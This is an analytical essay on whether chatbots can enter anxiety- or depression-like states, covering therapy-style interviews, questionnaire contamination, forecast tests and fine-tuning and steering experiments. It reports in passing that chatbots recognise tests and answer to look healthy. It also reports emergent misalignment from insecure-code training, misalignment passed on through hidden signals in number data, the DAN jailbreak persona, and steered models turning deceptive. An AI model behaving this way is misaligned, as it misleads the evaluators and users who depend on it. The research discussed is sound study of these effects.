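Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They assured the chatbots that they were "safe, supported and heard", asked them open questions from a list written for therapists, and then gave them a large battery of clinical tests. They had to reword some items, changing "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users".

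The chatbots also gave matching accounts of their own histories. Gemini compared its early training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and described the people who later corrected it as strict parents. Grok wrote that its training had left it with a lasting vigilance. Claude, however, repeatedly declined the role, said it had no feelings and turned the conversation back to the user's well-being.

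The test scores were sometimes extreme, but they depended on how the researchers presented the questions. In one mode, ChatGPT scored 80, the maximum, on a worry questionnaire when it received the items one at a time, but 16, the minimum, when it received them all at once. Gemini's most capable version instead scored higher on the GAD-7 when it received all the items at once, with 19 compared with 15 one at a time. ChatGPT and Grok often recognized a complete questionnaire and then gave healthy answers, which suggests that they were responding to being tested.

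In a later experiment, Khadangi and colleagues varied only the interviewer's manner. Each of four styles had 25 sessions, and every session ended with the same GAD-7, one item at a time:

| Interviewer's style | Mean GAD-7 score (0–21) | Sessions scoring moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral structured interview | 0.04 | 0% |
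| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

The chatbots named the test correctly in all 100 sessions, so recognizing it doesn't by itself lead to healthy answers. An anxiety test that gave the same patient a score of 14 with one clinician and zero with another would be of little use for diagnosis, even though patients may also be more open with a sympathetic interviewer.

If the warm conversation really did put the chatbots into an anxious state, that in-context state should affect more than their answers about feelings. Khadangi and colleagues included unrelated requests, such as recipes and factual questions, in their experiments. The chatbots fully completed 86% of them, and themes from the therapy sometimes appeared in the answers. Those themes show that the earlier conversation was still influencing the text, which would happen with or without anxiety.

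Khadangi and colleagues argue more narrowly that the chatbots have a stable way of describing themselves, organized around training, evaluation and constraint, and they make no claim about suffering. These themes appeared just as often in the first answer of a session whether or not the chatbot would later see its earlier answers. They also appeared in a performance review with no therapist. This is good evidence that the themes don't depend on a long conversation. It is weaker evidence of an inner conflict, because training, evaluation and limits are most of what a chatbot can accurately report about its own past. The emotional themes, which are the ones relevant to anxiety, depended on the interviewer. They appeared about twice per answer in the warm and cognitive-therapy sessions, but less than once every two answers in the other two.

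The scores were also inconsistent. Neuroticism is a tendency toward worry and other negative emotions, so people with high anxiety scores usually score high on it too. Yet all three chatbot families scored comparatively low on neuroticism, including Gemini, which had the highest anxiety scores. Fedorinina and colleagues found high neuroticism in almost every model they tested, using a different questionnaire in a different language.

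### Tests the models have already read

Most psychological questionnaires are available online, along with their scoring rules, so they may be in a model's training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four of these questionnaires, which cover personality, values, moral views and dark traits. When the key word of an item was blanked out, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The models also matched items almost perfectly to the traits they measure. When asked to answer so as to get a particular score, GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points per item, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale.

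A model could produce some of these results without having memorized the inventories. Anyone who understands English can guess that "is talkative" belongs to extraversion, and can choose an answer that makes a person look extraverted. When Han and colleagues gave models only an inventory's name and an item's number, the items the models reconstructed were on average no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait was. The missing-word test is stronger evidence of memorization, at least for GPT-5. None of the four inventories measures anxiety or depression, but the chatbots named the GAD-7 every time, which suggests that clinical tests are familiar to them too.

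A model familiar with a questionnaire can fill it in as either an anxious patient or a healthy person would, so familiarity may raise or lower its score depending on which of the two the prompt suggests. This would explain how the same well-known test could produce a score of zero in one conversation and 14 in another. Rewording the items, as Ben-Zion and colleagues did to reduce the effect of training data, offers limited protection because a model can infer what an item measures even if the new wording wasn't in its training data.

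### Order, wording and agreement

Even if no model had seen a test before, the way models choose answers could distort the results. Lin reports that changing the labels or order of answer options can give the same model a different personality profile, and that models have agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". People's answers to a good personality test group by trait, but Lin's workflow paper reports that some models' answers group mainly by whether agreeing with an item raises or lowers the score. A total score from such answers partly measures how readily a model agrees.

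Researchers who study anxiety scores have tested for some of these problems. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues gave 12 models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire with the four answer options in all 24 possible orders, and again with every item reworded. Only six models answered consistently enough to stay in the study. The standard was lenient, because a model could pass with a correlation just above 0.5 between its original and reworded answers, well below the usual benchmark for tests given to people. GPT-4 was one of the six, and Ben-Zion and colleagues also shuffled the answer options, so their order is very unlikely to explain the rise in GPT-4's anxiety score from 31 to 68.

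Both studies collected answers at temperature zero, where a model nearly always chooses its most probable answer. Lin, citing Löhn and colleagues, warns that the setting that gives the most reliable scores may be the least like ordinary use. Lin also cites their audit of 25 studies that gave human psychological tests to language models in concluding that the evidence needed to interpret such scores is often missing.

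### Scores as predictors of behavior

An anxiety questionnaire can be useful even if it doesn't measure anxiety in a model and nobody knows what it does measure. If a model makes more mistakes whenever its score is high, for example, the score can warn users to expect them. Researchers who defend the questionnaires this way give up the claim that the model is anxious, and need only show that the score predicts behavior on another task.

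Coda-Forno and colleagues have the most direct evidence for anxiety. They placed texts about something frightening or a neutral fact before questions designed to reveal social bias. One question described a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. They also measured each model's anxiety score after each text, and higher scores went with more biased answers.

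The effect was small compared with that of adding any text at all. In the study's statistical model, a neutral text of harmless facts about doubled the odds of a biased answer and an anxious text nearly doubled them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each additional unit of the anxiety score raised the odds by about another 8%. The score therefore added some information, but a developer trying to limit bias would apparently have had to consider neutral text as well.

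GPT-4 and Claude-1 showed no positive link between anxiety scores and bias. Both were much less biased than the other models, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the bias test got into GPT-4's training data, so the fault may lie with the bias test rather than the anxiety score. The result still weakens the case for calming GPT-4, because Ben-Zion and colleagues justify their relaxation texts partly by the earlier finding that anxiety-inducing prompts increase bias. They found that the texts lowered GPT-4's anxiety score, but they did not test whether its bias or its performance on any other task improved.

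Evidence from personality tests is mostly discouraging. *The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) found that the traits models report do not reliably predict what they do. Giving a model a persona changed its answers about itself in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behavior. Lin describes a stranger result from simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a participant receives orders to shock another person. Models told to be highly agreeable refused much earlier than models with no assigned personality, although researchers who trusted the label might have expected them to be the most obedient.

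Measures that don't ask a model to describe itself have done better. Lin cites a test, adapted from a method for studying people's implicit attitudes, of how positively or negatively a model treats 5,000 neutral words. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model wrote. This high correlation is less surprising because both the test and the outcome concern the emotional tone of words. For anxiety, Lin suggests looking for expressions of uncertainty, negative language and hesitation. Researchers could measure these while the model does ordinary work, without a questionnaire that it may recognize.

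Defending the use of anxiety scores requires a stricter test than any of these. Researchers could choose a task in advance, such as finding errors in computer code, and precede it with texts of equal length that raise the score by different amounts. They should then check whether the score predicts the model's mistakes better than a simpler measure, such as the number of negative words in each text. If the word count predicts them just as well, the questionnaire adds nothing. If the anxiety score does better across many texts and several models, developers would have a reason to use it, regardless of what it measures.

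## How can a real change of state be told from a continuation of text the model has read?

Unlike a rat that fails to escape a shock, a language model has read clinical textbooks, questionnaires and patients' memoirs, so it can produce the expected symptoms just by continuing a text as similar texts usually continue. When GPT-4 scored as highly anxious after a story about an ambush, it gave the answers anyone would expect from this literature. Lin uses the term "mechanistic substitution" when an answer comes from a different process than the one the test assumes. Lin also argues that human anxiety requires a persistent self, an experience of time and a body that threats can harm, none of which researchers have established in language models. Those are good reasons for doubt, but researchers can't work out from them what to measure.

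In a framework published in November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber set out three criteria and propose measurements. Suppose a researcher claims that repeated failure has put a chatbot into a state like a helpless patient's. To meet the *cause criterion*, the researcher must show that the failures changed something in the chatbot. To meet the *alternatives criterion*, the researcher must rule out every explanation that involves no process shared with people. The most important of these is the *extrapolation explanation*, that the chatbot is giving the response its training text makes likely. The *correspondence criterion* requires evidence that the chatbot's process matches one theory of human helplessness better than rival theories do.

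### Comparing a model with an identical copy

A researcher can copy a language model exactly, give a trauma narrative to only one copy, and run both many times. If the copies then reliably behave differently, the narrative caused the difference, although the comparison doesn't show which part of it did. Clinicians can't examine the person a patient would have been without a trauma, so they have to rely on population norms or what they can learn about the patient's earlier life.

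Using copies of a model also removes a flaw in the experiments on helpless dogs. The psychologist Russell Church pointed out that a dog and its yoked partner are different individuals. Each shock ends when the dog in control presses the panel, so the timing suits that dog's behavior better than its partner's. Testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Each copy repeatedly played a game that required two answers, each A or B. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, while its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both then learned a new task, and the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs.

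Control had also changed what the copies practiced. Those with control gave the rewarded answers in 4,039 of 4,096 games, compared with 634 for their twins. So in a second experiment, Schulz trained both twins on the same prewritten answers and gave them the same number of rewards, but only one twin's rewards depended on the answers. That twin again learned faster, so different practice can't be the whole explanation.

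A researcher should also establish what kind of change occurred. Schulz and Scheuber define an *ability* as what a model can do when the situation calls for it, and a *disposition* as what it does while its abilities are intact. A chatbot that stops solving puzzles after many failures may have lost the ability to solve them. If it still solves them when explicitly asked to try, it is more like a dog that can jump the barrier but doesn't. Researchers can't determine which kind of change occurred from a questionnaire score. For example, they can't tell from the rise in GPT-4's anxiety score whether the model had become worse at anything or would have made different choices.

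Starting a new conversation shows whether the change is in the context or in the weights. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) produced a lasting state by training models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to coding, for example by claiming humans should be enslaved. The therapy themes that Khadangi and colleagues found in unrelated answers are not evidence of a lasting state, because the therapy was still in the context.

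If researchers measure learning, starting a new conversation is not enough to isolate a change in the model's weights. A training procedure also stores running statistics on past updates, which affect the size of the next one. Schulz reset these statistics so that only the weights carried over. Two models that answer identically can also learn at different speeds merely because their weights differ in scale, so Schulz rescaled some of the weights without changing any of the model's answers.

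### Three routes into a state

Neuropsychologists have long had to rule out alternative explanations for a test score. A patient may do badly on a memory test because of a brain injury, poor concentration or a deliberate effort to fail. One way to detect deliberate failure is a recognition test with two options per question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right by guessing, so a score far below half suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. Schulz and Scheuber conclude from this that each alternative explanation needs its own test, separate from the score in question.

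Which explanations need testing depends partly on how the state came about. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish three routes:

- *Description*: the input names, describes or shows the state. Examples are a trauma narrative, an instruction to act depressed, and training on gloomy replies.
- *Consequences*: the state follows from the outcomes of the model's own actions, such as lost rewards or tools that keep failing, and nothing in the input names it.
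- *Perturbation*: an experimenter directly changes the weights or the model's internal activity, much as a surgeon might damage part of an animal's brain.

An experiment can combine these routes. The slot-machine experiment used consequences, but it also used description when it hinted at a hidden pattern. Consequences can also become a kind of story, because a record of ten lost bets in the context is text the model can continue.

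Schulz and Scheuber illustrate why the route matters with a 2004 experiment on people by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps. One group received a shock after seeing a certain face, another watched someone else receive the shock, and a third was only told that the face predicted a shock. When the face was clearly visible, all three groups showed the same fear response, measured by skin conductance. When Olsson and Phelps showed the face too briefly for anyone to see it consciously, the people who had received or watched the shock still responded, but those who had only been told about it did not.

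More recent work casts some doubt on responses to unseen faces. Bruchmann, Gespers and colleagues (2026), in *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces*, taught 40 people to associate certain faces with loud screams and then flashed the faces for 17 milliseconds. Among people who had learned the association well, an early brain response was stronger for the scream faces when they could see the faces, but not when they reported seeing nothing. Bruchmann and colleagues also describe earlier results on skin conductance as inconsistent. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, found no convincing evidence that people acquire fear without awareness. But they excluded experiments that, like Olsson and Phelps's, hid the stimulus only after learning.

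Two subjects can respond identically for different reasons, and a researcher who records only the response will not notice. This applies to machines whether or not the 2004 result holds up. A state induced by description isn't necessarily fake, however. *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?* describes experiments in which Field and colleagues told children about a scary monster called Makis. The description alone made the children afraid of the monster; they reported more fear, showed stronger physiological responses and avoided it. Fear is harder to identify in a language model because the model can use the same words that might frighten it to infer how a frightened person would answer.

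Perturbation avoids this difficulty if every condition uses the same input, because the text then can't explain a difference in the output. But experimenters often compute the pattern they add to a model's activity from texts about the target emotion, so the output may still draw on descriptions of that emotion. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added patterns for pain and other emotions. One model named pain in only 2.2% of its reports on its own state, but an unaltered model that read its answers recognized pain in 79% of them. Asking a model how it feels can therefore miss a change that shows in its writing. At the same strength, the altered models often stopped answering the question and wrote in the voice of the injected emotion, which could mean the pattern made them play a character.

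### The forecast test

If people who know the psychological literature can predict a model's score from the experiment's materials, the score may be just what that literature makes likely. Schulz and Scheuber turn this idea into a *forecast test*, with other language models as the readers because they know the literature and cost little. The researchers proceed as follows:

1. They choose the text and the measure, and state in advance how close a prediction must come to count as correct.
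2. They recruit at least two forecasting models from developers other than the one that made the model under study. If possible, at least one of them should have finished training before the study appeared.
3. They show each forecaster the text and ask it to predict the score of a healthy adult who has read it, and then the score of a language model that has read it. They repeat the question in several wordings.
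4. They ask each forecaster whether it knows the study.
5. They run the actual experiment repeatedly to see how much the scores vary by chance.
6. They compare every observed difference with the forecasts and publish both.

The forecasters have to come from other developers because a copy of the model under study shares its weights. If the copy predicted the score correctly, the same weights might just have given the same answer twice, and if it failed, that might be because language models are poor at predicting their own behavior without special training. A model from another company shares little with the model under study except the public literature. The forecasters are asked about a human reader so that their forecasts depend on what that literature contains about people, rather than on how today's chatbots behave.

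Schulz and Scheuber applied the test to the trauma-narrative experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, using the original materials. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B forecast how a person's anxiety score would change. They reported GPT-4o's forecasts separately because OpenAI also made GPT-4, the model tested in the original experiment. All four models responded that they were unfamiliar with the study. The first three predicted that the score would rise after the trauma narratives and fall after the relaxation texts, and they got the size of both changes right, though not the score for each separate condition. The experiment's main results are what one would expect from the text alone, so they can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state.

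The forecasts missed two results. The first was the fall in GPT-4's score after the vacuum-cleaner manual. This fall did not recur when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on their four models, so it may have been chance or a peculiarity of GPT-4. The second was that Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecaster had predicted, and it did so in repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber consider this a good starting point for investigating what happens inside Claude, but not evidence of a state.

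### What a correct or missed forecast proves

A correct forecast does not show that the model lacks the human process. If GPT-4 really did become anxious in a human way, its scores would also match what the literature predicts, so the forecast would still be correct. People's responses can be predicted too. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. The accuracy of those predictions does not show that the participants were only continuing a text.

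Extrapolating text and having a process may also not be mutually exclusive. A program that is very good at predicting what a frightened person will write may have learned to compute something like what fear does in that person. The extrapolation explanation is right only if it hasn't, but a forecast can't test this because it concerns only the output.

A missed forecast is not proof either. The forecasters may have misread the text, or their developers' safety training may have distorted their predictions. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* mentions important blind spots in such predictions, especially about gender, ethnicity and social norms, so a surprising result on one of these topics might reflect only the forecasters' weaknesses. The subject's training could also explain the miss. For example, Claude's developer may have trained it to report being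 calm more readily than other chatbots do.

How much a forecast's success or failure should change anyone's mind depends on how accurate forecasters are about models that merely extrapolate and about models that have the human process. Nobody has measured either rate. Suppose forecasters are right 95% of the time about the first kind and 90% of the time about the second. A correct forecast would then barely favor extrapolation, by 95 to 90, and a missed forecast would favor the human process by 10 to 5, a factor of only two. If the two rates were equal, neither outcome would help distinguish the two kinds of model.

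Researchers could begin to estimate these rates. Experiments on people would show how often forecasters are right when the human process is certainly present. To estimate how often they are right when it is absent, researchers could tell a model to answer as a fictional character and check how often the forecasts match its answers. This second estimate would be approximate, since a model playing a frightened character might still compute something like fear.

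Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that their rule may reject true cases, and they prefer this error to accepting a false claim about a human process. That preference is reasonable when someone proposes to test therapies on a chatbot, because the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to draw conclusions about patients. The test also needs only a few hundred requests to the forecasting models. It is best at identifying experiments that could not have settled the question, such as the trauma-narrative study.

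### Telling a copy instead of training it

The forecast test requires a text that forecasters can read, but a lasting state is in the model's weights. Giving forecasters a summary of the training instead would test only whether they can guess how the experiment came out. For these states, Schulz and Scheuber propose a *told copy*. Researchers take the model as it was before the training, put the training examples or a written history of the training into its context, and measure it in the same way as the trained model. If the told copy shows the same change, the training may have done no more than a description would. If it doesn't, the training did something these descriptions could not.

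Schulz's experiment on control still needs this test. One untrained copy of the model could read a record of the games and rewards of a copy that had control, and another could read the record of that copy's twin. Both would then learn the new task with the record still in their context. If the reader of the first record learned faster, a description of control would be enough to explain the advantage. But each record would cover 512 games, and Qwen3-0.6B is so small that it might not be able to use a record that long. The researchers would first have to show, on a separate task, that it can.

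Reading and training also affect models differently in general. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes experiments that gave models the same information either in the context or through training. Overall, models applied it more flexibly when it was in the context. A told copy may therefore differ from a trained one for reasons unrelated to the state. Schulz and Scheuber accept that a told copy without the change is weaker evidence than a missed forecast.

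Even a clear difference between the two copies would not show that the trained one shares a process with people. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which training GPT-4.1 on insecure code made it broadly misaligned. The researchers had this model write sequences of numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned. A copy that was only given the numbers to read would probably not change, because nothing in them is about misalignment. That difference would rule out the explanation that the trained model is continuing text it has read, but it would hardly be a reason to compare the model with a human patient.

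### The model as a character

A told copy can't rule out the *persona explanation*, that a character the model learned from text produces its behavior. Schulz and Scheuber cite a model rewarded for giving incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, it began to mention characters such as DAN, a persona users had invented to make chatbots ignore their safety rules. Rewards can strengthen such a character even if no text in the training describes it. Similarly, a chatbot that loses many games might start to write like a defeated person without having learned anything about its lack of control.

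Researchers can test this in two ways. They can tell an untrained copy of the model to play the character and see whether the same change appears, or they can remove the internal feature associated with the character from the changed model and see whether the change remains.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares four models trained on insecure code with the original versions of the same models, which were either told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. The researchers scored how evil each model's answers were to 2,000 ordinary user prompts. In the trained models, answers became less evil as the prompts became less similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. The correlation was −0.08 for models told to be evil and +0.43 for those shown the examples. Li and colleagues conclude that the trained models had not simply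 acquired an evil persona.

The researchers' evidence is good against the explanation that a character takes over every conversation. It is weaker against the explanation that the model adopts a character more readily when a prompt resembles its training, because that would produce the same pattern. One of the four models, Olmo, was also an exception to the average result. Its correlation was almost the same whether the researchers had trained it (−0.65) or told it to be evil (−0.66).

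### The remaining alternatives

An alternative explanation, in Schulz and Scheuber's sense, involves no human process. For example, a chatbot might keep betting because its instructions hinted at a hidden pattern. The suggestion that an urge to recover losses overrode the chatbot's estimate of the odds is instead a theory of a human process, and it has to be weighed against other such theories under the correspondence criterion.

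Besides extrapolation and personas, Schulz and Scheuber list seven alternative explanations. Three are familiar from the anxiety questionnaires: the test may not measure the state in a machine, the answer format may distort the score, and the model may have memorized the items. The other four matter most for states that researchers create by training or intervention.

A trained change may depend on surface features of the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. On average, such format changes roughly halved the misalignment that training produced. Researchers should therefore test for the state in formats that the training did not use.

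When a language model grades the replies, the scores may be wrong. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's evilness scores with human scores for 200 answers and found a correlation of 0.60. They consider this reliable enough, and it may be for averages over many prompts, but the score for any single answer could still be quite inaccurate.

An intervention may also cause *general damage*. A chatbot that has become worse at everything will give up on puzzles too, so researchers need to check that its unrelated abilities are intact.

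Finally, the *mechanics of training* can change a model regardless of the training's content, for instance through practice, or because a network that has trained for a long time may learn new tasks more slowly. Researchers usually check for this with a copy trained for the same number of steps on neutral material. Schulz included copies that went through the shared part of the training but learned nothing from rewards. These copies later learned the new task about as fast as the copies without control. The difference between the twins therefore came mostly from the benefit of having had control, and the model that looked helpless next to its twin had hardly been harmed.

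## Can a disorder-like state be produced inside a model by training or intervention?

Instead of putting a frightening story in the context, researchers can try to induce a disorder-like state by changing the model itself, through further training or by intervening in its internal activity. Direct intervention is still rare. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 25 studies of emotion and psychopathology in language models, and only three used direct intervention to induce a state.

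### Training on depressive choices

*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, by Nicola Milano and Davide Marocco, tests whether a model that learns to make the choices a depressed person would make also begins to write like a depressed person. Another language model wrote 1,000 everyday situations for depression and 1,000 for paranoia. For each situation, it received the diagnostic manual's definition of one symptom, such as anhedonia or suspicion of exploitation, and wrote responses to match. A depressive response to a party invitation was "I won't go. I'll just bring everyone down anyway."

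Milano and Marocco then gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B each situation with four numbered responses, two healthy and two maladaptive, and trained them to answer with the number of a maladaptive one. The training adjusted the models only on that number, so they were never trained to write gloomy sentences. For comparison, Milano and Marocco trained another version of each model on the healthy choices.

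The training changed how the models completed sentences. After "I feel", the healthy version's most likely next words were "grateful" (40%) and "excited" (9%), while the depressive version's were "tired" (8%), "sad" (5%) and "nothing" (4%). Part of this gap may come from the healthy version's training, which probably made it more cheerful than an ordinary chatbot.

The researchers also gave the models clinical questionnaires and calculated how much probability each version placed on the pathological answers. As controls, they trained two more versions of Qwen, one to choose responses at random and the other to choose negative responses that were not based on any diagnosis.

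| Qwen's training | Depression inventory | Paranoia scale |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 13% | 15% |
| Depressive choices | 88% | 26% |
| Paranoid choices | 23% | 92% |
| Random choices | 32% | 36% |
| Generally negative choices | 82% | 66% |

The depression score alone can't distinguish the depressive version from the generally negative one, because their scores of 88% and 82% are within each other's margin of error. But on the paranoia scale, only the depressive version mostly chose the healthy answers, so the training produced something more specific than a preference for unhappy answers. The depressive version also scored about 80% on anxiety. That fits patients, who are often both depressed and anxious, but it would also fit a model that had become somewhat negative in general.

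### How circular is the test?

The questionnaire result is partly circular. The training responses came from definitions of symptoms such as loss of pleasure, worthlessness and indecision, and the depression inventory covers the same symptoms. In both the training and the inventory, the model answers by giving the number of an option. A model could learn the training task by picking whatever a depressed person would pick, and the same rule would give it a high score on the inventory. The score confirms that the model learned the rule and can apply it to new wording, but it is weak evidence that the model acquired anything else.

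The sentence completions are better evidence because they required a different kind of response. But the options the models learned to choose included a great many depressive sentences. Milano and Marocco argue that the most efficient way to predict a depressed person's actions is to simulate such a person, and that for a language model "to act consistently is to simulate the persona". This may well be right, but it means accepting much of the persona explanation.

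The researchers also compared the trained models with role-play. When told to act paranoid, a Qwen model without the further training kept adding that it was only an AI and urging the user to seek help. The trained version described a boss giving it the silent treatment and friends spreading rumors, without such disclaimers. This is weak evidence that the trained version wasn't role-playing, because the disclaimers come from the original model's safety training, and the further training may have removed that habit. The researchers also didn't report questionnaire scores for the role-playing model, so it is unclear whether its profile would have differed from the trained one's.

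A less circular experiment would train a model on some symptoms of a disorder and test it for others. For example, it could train the model only on social withdrawal, then measure how much work the model will do for a reward. Training text describes these symptoms together, so the model might show the untrained symptom by imitating what that text describes. The experiment would therefore still need a comparison copy that is only told to act as if it had the disorder.

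Milano and Marocco made only a limited check for general damage. They measured how much the healthy and depressive versions of each model differed in their word probabilities (zero means identical), both on personal sentences and on factual ones such as "The capital of France is". The difference was 0.23 on personal sentences and 0.10 on factual ones for Qwen, and 0.19 and 0.13 for Llama. The training had therefore changed Llama's factual predictions about two-thirds as much as its personal ones. The models may still have completed the factual sentences correctly, but without tests of arithmetic, reasoning or factual knowledge, it is hard to rule out that the training made them worse at unrelated tasks.

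The random-choice version is a useful control because it went through similar training without a depressive pattern to learn. It is probably a fairer baseline than the healthy version. The depression score was 88% after depressive training, compared with 32% for the random-choice version, which is still a large effect. Milano and Marocco did not look inside the models to see what had changed.

### Symptoms that activate one another

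According to the *network theory* of mental disorder, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom set out in 2017, the symptoms of a disorder cause one another. This differs from a disease in which one underlying problem causes several symptoms, as when a tumor causes both headaches and blurred vision. For example, criticism makes a person feel guilty, guilt lowers their mood, low mood makes them feel hopeless, and hopelessness deepens the guilt. The person can then remain depressed long after the criticism has stopped.

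Whether such a loop lasts depends on how strong its links are. Suppose each day's guilt is half as strong as the previous day's low mood, and vice versa. After five days, about 3% of the original strength remains, and the person recovers. If each is instead as strong as the other was the day before, neither fades. On this theory, a person has a disorder when the links are strong enough to keep the symptoms going without the original trigger.

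Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, looked for such loops in 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. (This team, which includes Borsboom, is not the one that ran the slot-machine experiments.) They chose the network theory because they could apply it without assuming that a machine has a body or feelings. They claim that the models contain a network of symptoms, and that activating it causes the kind of problems the theory predicts.

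The researchers picked six symptoms of depression and six opposing symptoms of mania, such as guilt versus lack of remorse and risk aversion versus risk-seeking. They trained a sparse autoencoder on sentences labeled with these symptoms to find a pattern in the model's activity for each one. They could then measure how strongly a sentence activated the pattern for guilt, or add that pattern to the model's activity to make its answers express more guilt.

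Each model then answered the same 30 questions 50 times. The questions included "Are you generally sad and depressed?" and others about energy, self-esteem and handling criticism. For each question, the model could see its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one, so it couldn't just repeat itself. For the first 25 rounds, the researchers added one symptom's pattern while the model answered the four questions most closely related to it. They added nothing for the last 25.

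The other symptoms of the same diagnosis also became more active, while those of the opposite diagnosis mostly did not. Many remained active after the researchers stopped intervening. The researchers also used a statistical method to infer causes from data over time. They found that depression symptoms influenced one another in dense loops, as did mania symptoms, with few links between the two groups. Larger models had denser networks.

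These results show that steering some of a model's answers can change the rest, and that the change can outlast the steering. But only the text of the answers passed from one round to the next. A model that reads 29 despondent answers, presented as its own, will probably give another despondent answer. The instructions also told the model that it was "capable of subjective experience" and asked it to describe that experience. The loop therefore depended on the context as well as the model, and starting a new conversation would have broken it.

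A stricter test of the network would remove one symptom's pattern partway through. If guilt lowers a model's mood only through hopelessness, blocking hopelessness should stop guilt from lowering it. If the model is merely keeping its answers consistent, blocking any one symptom should have little effect on the others.

### The charge of pattern matching

Lee, Hwang and colleagues accept that their models were matching patterns in their training text, but argue that this describes the surface result, while the network describes the mechanism that produces it. They are right that both can be true, but for the same reason the spread of symptoms can't be evidence that the mechanism resembles a patient's. Clinical texts describe guilt and low mood together, and a larger model will have learned such associations more thoroughly, which would also explain why its network looks denser.

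They reply to the persona explanation by saying that personas are too vaguely defined to test. This is less convincing, because researchers could test the explanation by telling an untreated copy of the model to play a depressed character.

One reply concerns semantic coherence, the tendency of a model to stay consistent with earlier text. Network theory predicts that several symptoms active together are harder to suppress than one symptom of equal total strength. To test this, the researchers gave the models earlier answers in which either several related symptoms were active or a single symptom ran through all 30 answers. They then told the models to respond normally, sometimes promising a reward or threatening punishment.

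The instruction reduced the symptoms less when several were active. For example, a model might say that it does not experience self-esteem after answers dominated by one symptom, but still call itself unworthy of anything good after answers that expressed several. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but combining symptoms also increased their resistance more. In most models with fewer than 4 billion weights, a single symptom was harder to suppress than several. Lee, Hwang and colleagues argue that coherence can't explain the main result, because answers that all express one symptom are more coherent than answers that express several.

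That assumption is doubtful. A person who is sad, guilty, pessimistic and unsure of themselves is a recognizable character, but people rarely write about someone who responds with guilt to questions about energy, planning and risk, so a model may drop that pattern more readily. All 12 models also read the same earlier answers, which three of the larger models had written. The combined symptoms in this part of the study were therefore in text that most of the models hadn't written, and the extrapolation explanation fully applies.

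The researchers could test their assumption by repeating the experiment with a character who has no disorder, such as a keen gardener. If several connected traits of a gardener also resist correction more than one trait repeated 30 times, the resistance doesn't depend on the traits being symptoms of a disorder.

In a further experiment, the researchers steered a model while it counseled another model or played a game in which two players could share or steal coconuts. Adding the pattern for negativity bias made the model less helpful and more aggressive, deceptive, avoidant and apologetic. Steering toward opposite symptoms had somewhat opposite effects, which is evidence against general damage because a damaged model would be unlikely to err in opposite directions. The researchers also limited the strength of the steering so that the text did not degenerate. But a model can lose other abilities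 and still write fluent text, and they did not test those abilities.

### Inducing anhedonia

A depressed person who no longer enjoys music can usually still hear and recognize it. A convincing imitation of anhedonia in a machine should likewise change its choices but not its abilities. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment of this kind, *Reward valuation in large language models: Causal induction of anhedonia* (2026), by Melika Honarmand, Samin Mahdipour Aghabagher and Martin Schrimpf. They count it among the cases in which an intervention changed a model's disposition, as seen in its choices, but left its skills intact.

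An intervention that disturbs how a model values rewards might make it keep choosing an easy puzzle worth one point over a hard one worth ten, although it could still solve the hard one on request. This would cover only one part of anhedonia, attaching less value to future rewards. Anhedonia can also involve feeling less pleasure from rewards or learning less from them. The intervention can show that disturbing valuation is enough to change a model's choices, but not that the model has lost any pleasure or that the same disturbance underlies anhedonia in patients.

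Intervening on reward may affect reasoning as well as motivation. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "value neurons", whose activity tracks expected reward, and reports evidence that a model needs them for reasoning. A model that reasons worse without these neurons might look unmotivated only because it fails more often. As a control, the researchers switched off neurons that a similar method had linked to predicting the next word, and accuracy did not change. They acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with parts of the model that have unusually high activity, so the effect might not be specific to reward.

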